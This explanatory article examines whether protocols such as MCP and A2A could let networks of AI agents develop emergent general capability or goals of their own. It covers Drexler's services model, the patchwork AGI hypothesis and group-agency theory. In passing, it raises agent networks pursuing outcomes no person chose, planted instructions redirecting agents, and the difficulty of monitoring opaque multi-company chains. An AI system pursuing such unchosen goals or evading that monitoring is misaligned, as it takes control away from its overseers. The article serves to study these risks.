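# Whether shared interfaces between AI tools produce emergent general agency

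## How AI tools are linked, and what the question asks

A shared interface, or protocol, is a published set of rules that separately built programs use to exchange requests and results. The web and email both run on such protocols. Since late 2024, AI companies have adopted protocols that connect language models (the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude) to databases, calendars, code editors and each other. A language model alone takes in text and produces text, but once connected it can search a company's files, send an email, or pass part of a job to a model that another firm runs.

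Most people who build these connections want convenience. Some people hope, and others fear, that a network of limited programs might have broad abilities, or even aims, that none of the programs has by itself. Whether that could happen depends partly on how the protocols work, which is simpler than this idea suggests, and partly on how one defines "emergent", "general" and "agency".

### The connection problem

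When Anthropic, the maker of Claude, released the Model Context Protocol (MCP) in November 2024, it complained that every new data source required its own custom implementation. A tool is a function that a model can call to read, compute or change something outside itself, such as a weather lookup or a database query. To connect 10 AI applications to 100 tools without a common standard, programmers must write a connector for every pair, or 10 × 100 = 1,000 connectors. With MCP, each application and each tool needs only one adapter to the protocol, for a total of 10 + 100 = 110.

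Connecting M applications to N tools takes M × N connectors without a shared protocol, or M + N adapters with one. Hugging Face's *MCP Course* introduces this as the M×N integration problem. For 100 agents and 500 tools, *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) gives 50,000 connectors against 600 protocol implementations. The saving requires many applications as well as many tools, since a single application with 100 tools needs 100 connectors without the protocol and 101 adapters with it.

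The 1,000 pairings of applications with tools still exist under the protocol, but nobody has to plan them. A programmer who adds a 101st tool writes one adapter, and all ten applications can then use the tool, including those whose makers have never heard of it. An application can also use several tools in one task, and 100 tools form 4,950 pairs. An application may use a pair that no one has tried before, which is why a labour-saving standard raises a question about emergence.

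### One request through MCP

The Model Context Protocol documentation (2026) names three participants. The host is the AI application that a person uses, such as Claude Desktop or the code editor Visual Studio Code. A server is a program that provides tools, either on the same machine or over the internet. A client is a component inside the host that connects to exactly one server, so a host connected to three servers runs three clients.

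A person might ask a chat application about the weather in New York. *Tools* (2026), a chapter of the Model Context Protocol specification, contains the messages for this kind of request.

1. The client may first ask the server what it supports. The server replies with its identity, its capabilities and the protocol versions it accepts.
2. The client requests a list of tools. Each entry in the reply has a name, usually a description in ordinary language, and a schema, which is a machine-readable statement of the inputs that the tool accepts. Here the name is `get_weather`, and the one required input is a city name or zip code.
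3. The host collects the entries from all its servers and combines them with the person's question into one prompt for the model, a step that *Scalable LLM Agent Tool Access in the Cloud* (2026) describes.
4. The model produces a tool call: `get_weather`, with New York as the location.
5. The host intercepts that output, and the right client sends it to the server.
6. The server runs the function and returns a line of text (72°F, partly cloudy). The host adds the line to the model's context, and the model either answers the person or calls another tool.

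The model reads tool descriptions and writes requests, and the host handles all communication with the server. Because the model reads the descriptions at the time of use, a server's owner can change a tool without breaking anyone's code. Willison (2025) quoted a developer's remark that an ordinary programming interface is a promise to the people who wrote code against it, whereas a model can work out an MCP server afresh each time. The model can also use error messages. If it asks for a flight on a past date, the server returns a plain explanation, and the model can correct the date and try again.

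Model Context Protocol's *Architecture* (2026) divides roles so that servers are kept apart. A server should receive only the context it needs. It should not read the whole conversation or see into other servers, and anything that passes between servers goes through the host. So if a model rearranges somebody's trip using a weather server, a calendar server and a booking server, it uses them in turn, and the servers do not cooperate in any ordinary sense. If a new ability appears in an MCP system, the first place to look for it is the model and host.

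### The 2026 version, and what it leaves to the model

Descriptions of MCP written before July 2026 are out of date on how clients connect to servers. Until then, a client and server began with a handshake, in which they agreed on a protocol version and exchanged capabilities. A remote server could then issue a session identifier for the client to attach to every later request. This worked badly at scale because a large service runs many copies of the same server, and a request had to reach the copy that held its session unless the operator built a shared store (Jaiswal, *MCP 2026-07-28*, 2026). The specification of 28 July 2026 removed both the handshake and the session (Model Context Protocol, *Key Changes*, 2026). The protocol is now stateless, meaning that every request carries its own protocol version and the client's capabilities, so any copy of the server can answer it.

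A job that spans several calls still needs some memory. In the specification's example, a shopping server creates a basket and returns a label, or handle, `bsk_a1b2c3`, which the model must include when it adds an item. The basket's contents stay on the server, while the model's context carries the label from one call to the next. The Model Context Protocol (2026) project preferred this to hidden session state because "the model can see the handle and thread it between tools", according to its release announcement. A server can also pause a call to ask the user for a missing detail or a confirmation. An optional extension lets the server return a receipt for a long job so the client can check on it later.

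The same version discourages new software from using sampling, a feature that lets a server request text from the host's own model. Sampling will keep working for at least twelve months, but server authors who want to use a language model must now connect to one directly. In practice, this blurs the line between tools and agents, because an MCP "tool" may contain a model that its listed name and inputs don't reveal.

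These details affect a lot of software. OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted MCP in early 2025, according to *A2ABreak* (2026), a security analysis, and by July 2026 the project counted close to half a billion downloads a month of its main development kits. (Downloads are a loose measure of use.)

MCP leaves planning and choice to the model and the host application. According to its documentation, it "does not dictate how AI applications use LLMs" (large language models). The specification describes tools as "model-controlled", meaning that the model can select a tool and its inputs by itself. The model and the host application also determine the order of the calls, how far to trust a result and when to stop. The specification recommends that a person always be able to refuse a tool call, but the wording is "should" rather than the "must" used in many other provisions. An application without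 a confirmation step can still use the protocol.

### Handing over a task with A2A

MCP suits a caller that needs a particular function, while the Agent2Agent protocol (A2A), which Google released in April 2025, suits one that needs a result and leaves the method to somebody else's agent. An agent is a model run in a loop, where it chooses actions and receives their results as it works towards completing a task. The A2A Project's *A2A and MCP* recommends MCP for tools, which have well-defined inputs and outputs, and A2A for agents.

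*A2A v1.0* (Ghumare, 2026), a guide for programmers, describes a planning agent that needs a driving route without tolls from Mountain View to San Francisco airport, which another company's agent can supply. The planner first fetches that agent's card, a file at a fixed address on the company's website that lists the agent's skills, the addresses where it accepts work and how to authenticate. If the skills fit, the planner sends its request as an ordinary sentence. The other agent opens a task with an identifying number, and the task moves through a fixed set of states. It starts as "submitted", becomes "working", may stop at "input required" if a detail is missing, and ends as "completed", "failed", "canceled" or "rejected". While it waits, the planner can check the status from time to time, keep a connection open for updates, or leave an address for notifications. The route comes back as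 an "artifact" attached to the task.

The planner receives no information about the other agent's model, tools, memory or plan. A2A's designers assumed that companies would want to keep these private. Ghumare sees this opacity as the whole difference between A2A and MCP.

Many systems use both protocols. Jones and Blount (2026), in *Where A2A fits in the open agent ecosystem*, imagine a restaurant manager's agent that has to find an ingredient urgently. It reads the restaurant's inventory through MCP and deals with suppliers' agents through A2A, and those agents may call MCP servers of their own. In such a chain, no participant has to see everything. An MCP host holds the full conversation, while an A2A client holds a card, a task number and a status. If an odd result originates three handovers down, the agent at the top has little information for tracing it. A2A moved to the Agentic AI Foundation,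 which also hosts MCP, in August 2026, according to the foundation's *A2A joins AAIF’s open agentic stack* (2026). More than 150 organisations backed the protocol by then.

### Capability, agency and emergence

An orchestrator is the model or program that splits a task and assigns the pieces to tools or other agents, as the restaurant manager's agent does. A scaffold is the software around a model that supplies its instructions, memory, tools and control loop. In *Externalization in LLM Agents*, Zhou, Chai and colleagues (2026) call much the same thing a "harness", and argue that many of the largest gains in reliability have come from changing it without changing the base model. They compare this to a shopping list, which does not enlarge anyone's memory but replaces the hard task of recalling items with the easy one of recognizing them. So when a connected model succeeds at a task it used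 to fail, the task may have become easier without the model becoming more capable.

General capability means competence across a wide range of unrelated tasks. It is a matter of degree, and it differs from strength at a single task. A chess program that beats every human has almost no general capability. Current language models are fairly general before anyone connects them to other tools, which complicates the study of connected systems. If a network can handle contract law, chemistry and cooking, but the model at its center could already handle all three, the network did not produce the breadth. A clean test would need a system with only narrow parts, which excludes any system built around a large language model.

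Agency means goal-directed behaviour, in which a system chooses actions for their effect on some outcome and changes them when they stop working. A thermostat has agency in a minimal sense, but the kind that worries people involves planning over many steps and finding ways around obstacles. Agency is emergent when the connected system as a whole pursues a goal that is not simply the goal of one of its parts or of its operator. An agent that books a flight at its user's request has agency, but it isn't emergent because the goal is the user's.

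Emergence is the hardest of these words to pin down. In the weak sense, which is the useful one here, an emergent property of a whole follows from the interactions of the parts but is absent from each part. A flock of birds steers around a tower as one body, although each bird only keeps its distance from its neighbours, matches their direction and stays close. (Philosophers also discuss a strong sense, in which nobody could deduce the property even from complete knowledge of the parts. The debate about AI networks does not need it.)

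Even simple combinations of tools count as emergent in the weak sense. A calendar linked to a calculator can count the days until Easter, which neither could do alone. In *Large Language Models and Emergence*, Krakauer, Krakauer and Mitchell (2025) require at least a new, coarser description of the system that still predicts its behaviour without reference to the parts, as fluid dynamics predicts the flow of water from bulk quantities and ignores the molecules. They also deny that a sudden jump in performance shows emergence, since a program that works only when its last piece is in place will also improve abruptly. For example, an agent that needs four tools to file a tax return, and has three, fails every time. Adding the fourth through MCP would raise its success rate sharply from zero, but this would show only that the agent now had all the tools it needed. Krakauer and colleagues also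 observe that people rarely call an engineered system emergent when it does what its engineers built it to do. The same exclusion applies to a workflow that a programmer laid out in advance, however well it performs.

For Krakauer and colleagues, a system can have truly emergent capabilities without having emergent intelligence. They reserve the word intelligence for solving a broad range of problems quickly and with little effort, using a few compact ideas that carry over from one field to another. The inverse-square law, for example, applies to gravity, electrostatics and acoustics. A calculator contains many efficient methods for arithmetic, but it cannot draw an analogy between two of them or adapt one to a new purpose. A gifted mathematician, they write, is not just "a vast assemblage of diverse calculators". By the same reasoning, a model with 5,000 MCP tools can do more things than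 a model with 50, but it is more intelligent only if it also does better on problems for which it has no tool.

Their demand for economy is open to dispute. Someone who fears what a network of agents might do to a power grid will care whether the network can do it, and hardly at all about how elegantly. Their low estimate of language models also dates from September 2025, though their distinction between capability and general intelligence does not depend on it. Under that distinction, a longer list of completed tasks is evidence of capability, but evidence of general intelligence has to come from tasks nobody equipped the system to do.

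### Three claims and the evidence for each

People who discuss linked AI often slide between three claims, and one can accept the first while rejecting the other two.

The modest claim is that an interface makes existing abilities usable. A model that could already write a sensible reply to an angry customer, given the order history, can now read that history through the interface. Anthropic made this argument for MCP, describing capable models that lacked access to data. To test the claim, an experimenter would keep the model and the information fixed and change only the interface. If the model does equally well when a person pastes the order history into the chat, then it already had the ability, and the protocol supplied access and saved labour.

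A stronger claim is that the linked system can do what no single part can. The A2A Project makes this claim when it describes agents that coordinate to solve complex problems "that a single agent cannot". Sometimes a single agent only lacks information. The restaurant's agent cannot state a supplier's price because nobody has told it the price, and delegation solves that in the way a telephone call would. It would be far more interesting if several agents with the same information and tools solved a problem that the best of them could not solve alone. Ten agents use roughly ten times the computation of one and get ten chances at the answer, so a fair test compares them with the same agents working separately with the same total computation. The boldest form of this claim is the patchwork AGI (artificial general intelligence) hypothesis, which holds that general intelligence may first appear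 in a network of agents, none of which is general alone.

The third claim is that the linked system pursues goals of its own. This claim and the second are logically independent. A market arrives at prices that no single trader could work out, but few economists would conclude that the market has goals. Conversely, a network could push steadily towards an outcome that nobody chose while doing worse than its best member at every useful task.

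Harm or surprise alone is poor evidence for goals of this kind. A network with no aim may still do damage because its operator asked for it, an outsider planted an instruction, or two agents misread each other. Better evidence would be behaviour that keeps heading for the same outcome after somebody blocks the route or replaces one of the agents, when that outcome appears in no user's request and no component's instructions. An investigator would need a record of what every component received and sent to show this. Under A2A, separate companies hold those records, and each joined the network on the understanding that it could keep its agent's workings private.

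## The argument that linked narrow systems could become generally capable

The idea that a collection of limited programs could amount to a general intelligence is older than MCP and A2A. Drexler (2019) gave the most detailed early version in *Reframing Superintelligence*. He objected to how most people then pictured advanced AI, as a single artificial mind that pursues goals in the world and rewrites itself to become smarter. He thought companies would get the same abilities sooner, and more safely, from a growing stock of specialised systems.

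### General intelligence as a stock of services

Drexler's basic unit is the service, a system that does a bounded job on request, such as translating a document or recognising a face. The job can still require a great deal of knowledge. A superb translation service might need deep knowledge of psychology, chemistry and history, but it would only take in one text and return another.

Drexler's argument rests on automating research and development. If AI can gradually automate every human task, then it can automate the tasks that make up AI research, such as interpreting a client's request, proposing a design, testing it and upgrading it after feedback. Together, the systems that do these tasks form a service for making new services. If no existing system could do a customer's job, this service would develop one that could. Drexler called the result Comprehensive AI Services, or CAIS. In his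 slides for a January 2019 workshop, *The Comprehensive AI Services framework*, he wrote that the "C" in CAIS, for "comprehensive", fills the role of the "G" in AGI, for "general".

He also described how such a collection might find the right service for a task. He represented each possible task as a point in a space where similar tasks lie close together. Each service covers a patch of this space, like a tile on a floor, and small tiles can cover a floor as completely as large ones. To route a task, the system converts it into a list of numbers that gives its position, then looks for the nearest service. Drexler cited a search method that could already find the 100 nearest neighbours among more than ten million entries in milliseconds. A task that falls in a gap between tiles goes to a slower, more resource-intensive service, which trains a new system to fill the gap.

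The argument depends mostly on that last step, which turns CAIS from a long list of skills into something general almost by definition. Drexler more or less acknowledged this when he wrote that anyone who thinks an AGI agent could do more has either misunderstood the model or rejects it, perhaps as unfeasible. The doubt about feasibility is reasonable. A service that can build a competent system for any unfamiliar task has to understand unfamiliar tasks, and that makes it look a lot like the general intelligence that the collection was supposed to make unnecessary.

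Krakauer and colleagues reserve the word "intelligence" for a few compact ideas that carry over between fields, so they would not call even a very long list of skills intelligent. *Emergence is Overrated* (2026) replies that human intelligence is mostly brittle expertise in separate domains, so an "archipelago" of expert systems would be general intelligence too. This is a fair point about the domains the archipelago covers, but people can also learn new domains, if slowly. An archipelago would need something like Drexler's service-builder to do the same.

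### The patchwork hypothesis

*Distributional AGI Safety*, by Tomašev, Franklin and three others, all at Google DeepMind (December 2025, revised May 2026), updated the idea for networks of language-model agents. They define AGI as a system that can perform any task that humans routinely perform, and no single agent in their "patchwork" meets that standard. Drexler imagined companies building services on purpose, but Tomašev and colleagues worry most about a patchwork that nobody sets out to build, because no developer would be in a position to add safeguards along the way and people might not notice it at first.

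The argument starts from the uneven skills of AI agents. A model may reason at doctoral level on a hard problem and then make an embarrassing mistake on an easy one. Agents built on the same model also differ, because their developers give them different tools and scaffolds, and a scaffold that suits one field may make an agent worse at others.

On this account, the most capable models cost too much for the vast majority of jobs, so businesses buy cheaper specialists that are good enough. Tomašev and colleagues expect this to continue even if the best models become much cheaper, because a custom specialist may still cost slightly less.

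Routing combines the specialists by sending each task to the agent with the most skill or the most suitable tools. If no agent is good enough, the agents can split the task, reframe it or work on it together to get around limits such as how much text one model can hold in its context. Tomašev and colleagues would also count a system that includes people as a patchwork AGI, in a weaker sense, if the agents set the objectives and hired humans only for narrow jobs such as physical work.

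Routing requires communication, which shared protocols make possible. Tomašev and colleagues call MCP and A2A a "critical enabler" and suggest that the spread of such standards may matter as much to general capability as improvements in the agents themselves. As connections get cheaper, firms hand more work to agents and the network grows denser. The final premise is that the network's intelligence depends partly on its density, so a denser network would bring a patchwork AGI sooner. They give no date. Agents might at first lower measured productivity, as electricity and computers did while firms reorganised around them. But if the cost of integration fell to almost nothing, adoption could outrun the work on safety.

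Their example of a patchwork is a group of agents that produces a financial report. Agent A, the orchestrator, asks Agent B to search for market news and company filings. Agent C extracts figures such as revenue and net income from the filings. Agent D runs code to analyse the trends, and Agent A combines everything into a summary. Tomašev and colleagues conclude that the group can do financial analysis, although none of its members can.

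The example gives the argument only limited support, because agents B, C and D differ mainly in their equipment (a search engine, a document parser and a place to run code). One capable agent with all three tools could write the report alone, so the group has an ability its members lack only because somebody divided the tools among them.

### What connections add and what long chains cost

Joining two sets of tools allows many more combinations than the sets allow separately. Suppose two companies each sell a closed suite of 50 tools, and a job uses three different tools in a particular order. Each suite allows 50 × 49 × 48 = 117,600 such chains, so the separate suites allow 235,200 in total. If a shared protocol lets a user choose from all 100 tools, there are 100 × 99 × 98 = 970,200 possible chains. That is roughly four times as many without anyone writing a new tool, and all 735,000 added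 chains mix tools from both companies. The ratio grows with the length of the chain, reaching about 18 for chains of five tools.

Most of these chains, such as looking up the weather, resizing a photograph and then running the payroll, are useless. But if just one in 10,000 of the added chains were useful, the merger would have created more than 70 procedures worth having that neither company offered. Finding them is difficult, and a merger that quadruples the number of chains also quadruples the number that a blind search would have to try.

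Long chains are also more likely to fail. Suppose each step works 95% of the time, failures are independent, and any one failure ruins the result. A chain of 20 steps then succeeds 0.95²⁰ = 36% of the time. If each step works 99% of the time, the figure is 82%. A chain is more likely to succeed than fail if it has up to 13 steps at 95% per step, or up to 68 steps at 99%. Making each part slightly more reliable can therefore improve a network more than adding many connections.

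A network can use some of its agents to check the others. If a checker caught every failure and the agent then made one fresh attempt, a step that works 95% of the time would work 99.75% of the time, and the chain of 20 would succeed 95% of the time. Both assumptions are generous. Agents may be copies of one base model, which Tomašev and colleagues consider an advantage because copies are less likely to work at cross purposes, but copies are also likely to overlook the same mistakes. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (Zhu and Cai, 2026), a review of research on agents, lists correlated failure among the drawbacks of multi-agent systems. Handovers also add steps. In the financial example, Agent A has to write instructions that Agent C understands, and Agent C's figures have to reach Agent D intact, whereas a single agent would already have the figures.

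### How the premises have aged

The premise of uneven skills has become outdated the fastest. Tomašev and colleagues wrote that no individual model came close to the full range of human abilities, and that most models could not complete software tasks longer than three hours. As of late 2026, models often finish software tasks that take a skilled person a day or more.

Zhu and Cai explain that this progress is usually measured by the length of task, in human working time, that a model completes half of the time. Many employers would not accept a 50% success rate, and the test tasks are tidier than ordinary office work. A high score on software tasks is also weak evidence of ability in other fields. Even so, the progress weakens the case for a patchwork, because single agents can now complete long jobs that seemed to need a team when the paper appeared. If a day's work takes 300 steps, a model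 that finishes it half of the time has an effective success rate of about 99.8% per step, counting the mistakes that it catches and repairs.

Drexler's report also underestimated how general a single system could become. In 2019 he wrote that generality was "a challenge, not a default", and found it difficult to imagine what it would mean for one system to generalise across all human knowledge. Within a few years, a single language model could translate, write code and discuss case law. In 2023 Drexler accepted that language models had significantly, though not decisively, weakened his argument about complexity.

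The premise about cheap specialists is stronger, but many of today's specialists are general models that a company has trained further on a narrow set of examples or instructed to do a particular job. These models have broad abilities despite their narrow roles, so a network of them cannot show that narrow parts add up to a general whole. The saving from using a specialist also has to cover the cost of finding it, connecting it and checking its work. If a specialist saves two cents on a job but checking its work costs three, the general model is cheaper.

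Connecting AI tools has become easier, much as the hypothesis requires, and companies have adopted MCP and A2A quickly. The least supported part of the hypothesis is that a denser network would produce intelligence. Tomašev and colleagues say only that collective intelligence "may scale" with the number of agents and their interactions, given enough computation.

Others support this step by analogy with nature. Gharbawi, in *The gathering swarm*, a post on the Bank of England's staff blog, points out that ants build and navigate together by following chemical trails, and that no single neuron in a brain is intelligent. These cases show that a whole can be far more capable than its parts. But evolution shaped ant colonies and brains over millions of years, keeping the patterns of connection that worked. No comparable process has shaped the connections between a calendar server and a tax agent,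 apart from whatever users and markets happen to reward. Gharbawi also cites AlphaStar, DeepMind's system for the strategy game StarCraft II, as a collective of specialised agents. Those agents trained against each other, but only one played each match, so AlphaStar is better evidence that a group can help train a strong individual. Gharbawi concedes that the artificial systems he describes lack the agency and intentionality that general intelligence would need.

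### Whether integrated systems win

Critics of CAIS predicted early on that unified systems would outcompete collections of services. Richard Ngo's *Comments on Comprehensive AI Services* (2019), written after several conversations with Drexler, describes a dilemma in which powerful services are hard to make safe one by one, while weak services are hard to combine into anything that can compete with a unified agent.

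Ngo's main reason is that many complex tasks do not split cleanly. While writing his response, he had to keep an overall impression of Drexler's ideas in mind, and he constantly revised that impression. He could not see how one service could hold it while another wrote the response. A2A has the same problem today. The client sends a written request and gets a finished product back, so any information the client leaves out of the request does not reach the other agent.

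Ngo objected to modules whose roles and connections people have to specify, or at least understand, but not to modules as such, since the human brain has parts. Systems that learned a whole task from raw input to final output were already outperforming systems that engineers had divided into stages. He also noted that people use much the same mental faculties for most of what they do. If a hundred services all need to read, plan and judge what matters, it is cheaper to build one system that does these things well and use it in every service.

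Drexler argued in his report that an agent that does everything must contain the equivalent of many services and of the machinery that coordinates them, and that calling it a single mind only hides that structure. He cited a translation system in which a managing component sent fragments of each sentence to a few small "expert" networks out of a pool of thousands. The experts began with the same design and specialised during training without anyone assigning them subjects.

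The example supports Drexler by showing that division of labour can be efficient inside a single trained system. It also supports Ngo, because the experts and their manager learned to work together through a training process that adjusted them all. Programs that different companies build separately and connect through MCP have not been trained together, so they must rely on tool descriptions and messages.

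*Position* (2026) is a more recent defence of the modular route, and presents systems of agents as a foreseeable path to AGI. It begins from the "no free lunch" theorem, which implies that no learning method can be best at every conceivable problem. It then restricts the goal to problems that matter to humans, and argues that a system can solve these better by breaking them down and sending the pieces to agents with different built-in biases. The theorem alone cannot favour such a system over a single model, because a router and its specialists together are also one method, and the theorem applies to both. The advantage would have to come from how real problems divide, which Ngo and Drexler disagree about.

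So far, Ngo has been closer on how broad ability would arrive, since it came from training single models on enormous and varied collections of text. Drexler better anticipated how people would use that ability, because companies now place those models in products alongside search engines, databases, code runners and other models.

### Tools that turn into agents

Both versions of the argument need parts that stay limited, but commercial pressure favors less limited ones. In *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* (2016), the independent writer Gwern Branwen argued that tools which only inform or predict would lose out to agents that act. His first reason was economic, since an agent does not have to wait for a person to approve and carry out each step. His second was that agency also improves thinking, because a system learns and reasons better when it can choose which data to look at, how long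 to work on a problem and when to consult an outside source.

The AI industry has since moved the way Branwen expected. *Aren't AIs just tools?*, a page on the website for the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, observes that AI companies are making their systems more agentic because customers want it.

Drexler accepted that people would build agents, which he treated as one product among many, suited to bounded tasks. He expected somebody to build a full AGI agent unless others actively prevented it, but he disputed that such an agent would be worth much to people who already had comprehensive services.

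The trend has mixed implications for the patchwork hypothesis. Routing becomes easier because a network of agents can reorganise its own work, which a set of passive tools cannot do. But each part also becomes more general, so less of the system's general capability can be attributed to the network.

### Who supplies the generality

Ngo argued that combining modules to handle new tasks would itself require "a broad understanding of the world". He called the system that combines them an overseer, which corresponds to what people now call an orchestrator. In the financial example, Agent A has to know what belongs in the report, which facts to request, whether the answers make sense and how to weigh them against each other, which is most of what a financial analyst does. If Agent A can do the same for a legal brief and a clinical trial, it was already general before anyone connected it to B,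 C and D.

Tomašev and colleagues come close to conceding this. They suggest that a patchwork AGI could appear suddenly when someone introduces an orchestration framework that is better at distributing tasks and choosing tools. If so, the sudden gain would come from one component. *AGI Requires a Coordination Layer on Top of Pattern Repositories* (2025) goes further and argues that the coordinating layer is the missing part. The paper responds to critics such as Yann LeCun, a pioneer of neural networks who considers language models a dead end on the way to superintelligence. In its account, the models store patterns, and a separate layer with its own measurable settings controls how a system uses them. Engineers would have to design that layer, so this is very different from generality that appears unplanned once the systems are connected.

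Defenders of the hypothesis have two replies. The first is that a network may not need an orchestrator. Tomašev and colleagues think that agents could find each other through directories and borrow skills directly or buy them in a market, much as a city gets fed without anyone planning its meals. But each buyer would still have to recognise what it lacks and judge what it receives. The market would spread that judgement over many agents, but the agents that make such judgements today are general language models.

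The other reply concedes that the orchestrator is general but argues that it might still direct specialists to results it could never reach alone, because its competence is broad but shallow. A hospital can likewise perform heart surgery that its widely educated director cannot. This would be a real and important collective capability, but not the patchwork that Tomašev and colleagues describe, in which the generality itself comes from the connections.

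An experimenter could separate the orchestrator's contribution from the specialists' by changing one at a time. If the same specialists can handle only a few kinds of task under a weaker orchestrator, the system's breadth came from the orchestrator. If a strong orchestrator can still handle the full range of tasks without the specialists, but does each one less well, the specialists improved the quality of the work without widening its range.

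The protocols are an unlikely source of the generality, since they standardise how programs exchange messages but do not improve what the messages contain. Zhu and Cai distinguish having more possible actions from choosing better among them, and observe that a technical specification is no evidence that the agents using it are competent. An agent's A2A card can advertise tax advice whether or not the advice is any good. Tomašev and colleagues can accept this, because they claim that protocols let agents find and combine skills, much as telephones let a firm use distant experts without making anyone cleverer. Their claim depends on the skills already existing and on some agent being able to tell the good ones from the bad.

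### Signs that a patchwork AGI had arrived

A company can test a single model before release, but nobody releases a patchwork, and Tomašev and colleagues warn that it may have no clear moment of arrival. Their main criterion is that a network of agents should routinely solve tasks that no member can solve alone, across enough fields to count as general intelligence. They suggest watching for it in three ways:

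- tracking the hardest tasks that the most capable groups of agents can complete;
- measuring how often new collaborations between agents produce a new kind of ability;
- looking for stable clusters of agents that exchange a lot of information, which they call "intelligence cores".

The main criterion is sensible but hard to apply. A fair test requires equal tools and computation. Without them, even the financial report would qualify. The paper also does not specify how many fields are enough.

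Searching for clusters is the easiest of the three kinds of monitoring to automate, but also the easiest to misread. A shop's ordering and payment agents may exchange messages all day without forming anything like a mind, while a capable group might need only a few short messages.

Progress in single models also changes which tasks count as evidence for a patchwork, because a task that once required a group stops counting when the best individual agent can do it alone. If one agent could do everything that humans routinely do, no network containing it could meet the definition, however much the other agents added.

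## Whether a linked system could have goals of its own

A network could have every ability of a patchwork AGI and still have no goals of its own, just as a supply chain can turn ore into smartphones without having goals.

Philosophers have long argued over when a group counts as an agent, mostly with companies, courts and states in mind. More recently, AI researchers have proposed a causal test that an experimenter could in principle run on a machine.

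### Group agents

The philosophers Christian List and Philip Pettit developed the account of group agency that AI researchers cite most. List (2021), in *Group Agency and Artificial Intelligence*, applies it to machines. An agent, on this account, must meet three conditions:

- it has representational states, which encode how things are;
- it has motivational states, which encode how it would like things to be;
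- it can act on its environment on the basis of both.

A person who believes there is tea in the kitchen, wants some and goes to get it meets all three conditions: having beliefs, having goals and acting on them. A company can meet them too, through its accounts, its targets and the staff who carry out its plans.

These conditions don't require a brain. List thinks that biological, electronic and social "hardware" can all support agency, and he suggests viewing a company as an AI system that runs on people. A network of AI agents would combine the electronic and social kinds.

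List argues that we should take group agents literally because social scientists cannot explain what firms and states do without treating them as agents. In his view, if a property is indispensable to explaining how something behaves, we have provisional grounds to believe that the thing has it. This test excludes many groups, including pedestrians on a street and even workers on strike, who cooperate and may share an intention. So evidence that AI agents coordinate, however well, is not yet evidence that they form a group agent.

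### The discursive dilemma

A group's beliefs cannot always be found by adding up its members' beliefs. *Aggregating Sets of Judgments* (List and Pettit, 2004) shows why, using the example of a court of three judges. By law, the defendant is liable if and only if there was a valid contract (p) and the defendant broke it (q).

| | Valid contract (p) | Breach (q) | Liable (p and q) |
|---|---|---|---|
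| Judge 1 | yes | yes | yes |
| Judge 2 | yes | no | no |
| Judge 3 | no | yes | no |
| Majority | yes | yes | no |

Each judge is consistent, but majorities accept that there was a contract, accept that there was a breach, and reject the claim that there was both. Unless the law changes, the court has to overrule a majority on something to fix this. If it votes on the contract and the breach and derives the verdict from those votes, it finds the defendant liable although two judges disagree. If it votes on the verdict, it must deny either the contract or the breach, even though two judges accept each one.

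A group can even hold a view that none of its members holds. Suppose a defendant is liable only if three findings are all made, and each of three judges rejects a different one. Each finding passes by two votes to one, so a court that bases its verdict on these votes rules the defendant liable, although all three judges think the defendant is not liable.

List and Pettit proved that no procedure, majority voting included, can guarantee complete and consistent group judgments if it accepts every consistent combination of individual opinions, gives all members equal weight, and decides each proposition by the same rule from the opinions on that proposition alone. A group that drops the last requirement can let its earlier findings settle later questions. The members' opinions on all the questions together still determine the group's views, but nobody can work out its view on one question just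 by counting opinions on that question.

A short script could do the same for AI agents. Suppose three agents each check whether an invoice is genuine and whether it is within budget. The script takes the majority answer on each question and pays if both are yes. It may then pay an invoice that two of the three agents would have refused. The system has a judgment of its own, but not a goal, because the script would keep counting votes whatever happened to the money.

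A group can also avoid the theorem's conclusion by letting one member decide everything. The group's judgments are then consistent if that member's are, but they are only that member's judgments. A team of AI agents works this way if its orchestrator makes every decision.

### The causal test

*Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) defines agents as systems that would behave differently if their actions affected the world differently. A rock that happens to block a pipe perfectly is not an agent, because it would not change if the pipe were wider. A firm that sets its prices to maximise profit does qualify, since it would change them if it learned that its customers had become more sensitive to price.

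The main example is a mouse in the middle of three squares. The cheese is on the right with probability 0.9 and on the left otherwise. The floor is icy, so the mouse moves the way it chose with probability 0.75 and slips the other way with probability 0.25. Going right gets the cheese with probability 0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.70, against 0.30 for going left. If the experimenter changes the 0.9 to 0.1 and lets the mouse learn this, the figures swap, so the mouse should start going left and would fail the test if it still went right.

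The experimenter can also find out what the mouse wants. The mouse responds to changes in both the ice and the cheese. If the cheese no longer depends on where the mouse ends up, the mouse stops responding to the ice, which shows that it cared about its position only as a means of getting the cheese.

The test is stricter than the everyday idea of agency. A thermostat fails because it would keep working the same way if someone rewired the heater to cool the room. The thermostat and its designers together pass, because the designers would have built it differently if they had known about the rewiring. For the same reason, Kenton and colleagues count the training of a typical game-playing program as an agent but not the finished program, which has stopped learning. Language models are harder to classify because their internal settings are also fixed after training, but they can often make a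 new plan when their instructions describe such a change.

The result also depends on which variables the experimenter includes, and the procedure can mistake separate agents with the same goal for one agent. Kenton and colleagues give the example of a person and a robot assistant. Ten AI agents working on one user's task could produce the same error, so a finding of "one agent" would not by itself show that a collective agent had formed.

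### When several agents act as one

Jørgensen, Weichwald and Hammond extend this approach to groups in *Causal Foundations of Collective Agency* (2026). They ask whether a simpler model, in which the group is one agent with one goal, correctly predicts the effects of intervening on the members.

Their clearest example is the actor-critic method, a common way to train AI systems by reward. The critic predicts how much reward each action will bring, and the actor chooses the action that the critic rates highest. The actor's goal is a high rating and the critic's goal is accurate predictions, so neither has the reward as its direct goal. Jørgensen and colleagues proved that, in a one-step version, the pair still behaves as one agent that maximises the reward. A combination can therefore have a goal that neither part has, though in this case engineers intended it.

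They also proved a result in the other direction. If none of the parts that make up a supposed group agent changes how it operates in response to changes elsewhere, then the group is not an agent in any interesting sense, provided the simpler model meets certain technical conditions. ("Interesting" is needed because anything, including a rock, counts trivially as an agent that is indifferent between all outcomes.)

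When a group's parts do adapt, how close the group comes to agency can depend on how it makes decisions. Jørgensen and colleagues simulated five countries, with 1,000 citizens in total, that each voted on how much to pollute. They changed the citizens' preferences and tried to predict the new pollution levels by treating each country as one agent. Their predictions had 95.0% less error than assuming no change under a voting scheme that charges people for the costs their votes impose on others, and 88.6% less when the median vote won. When a randomly chosen citizen decided, the predictions were 9.3% worse than assuming no change.

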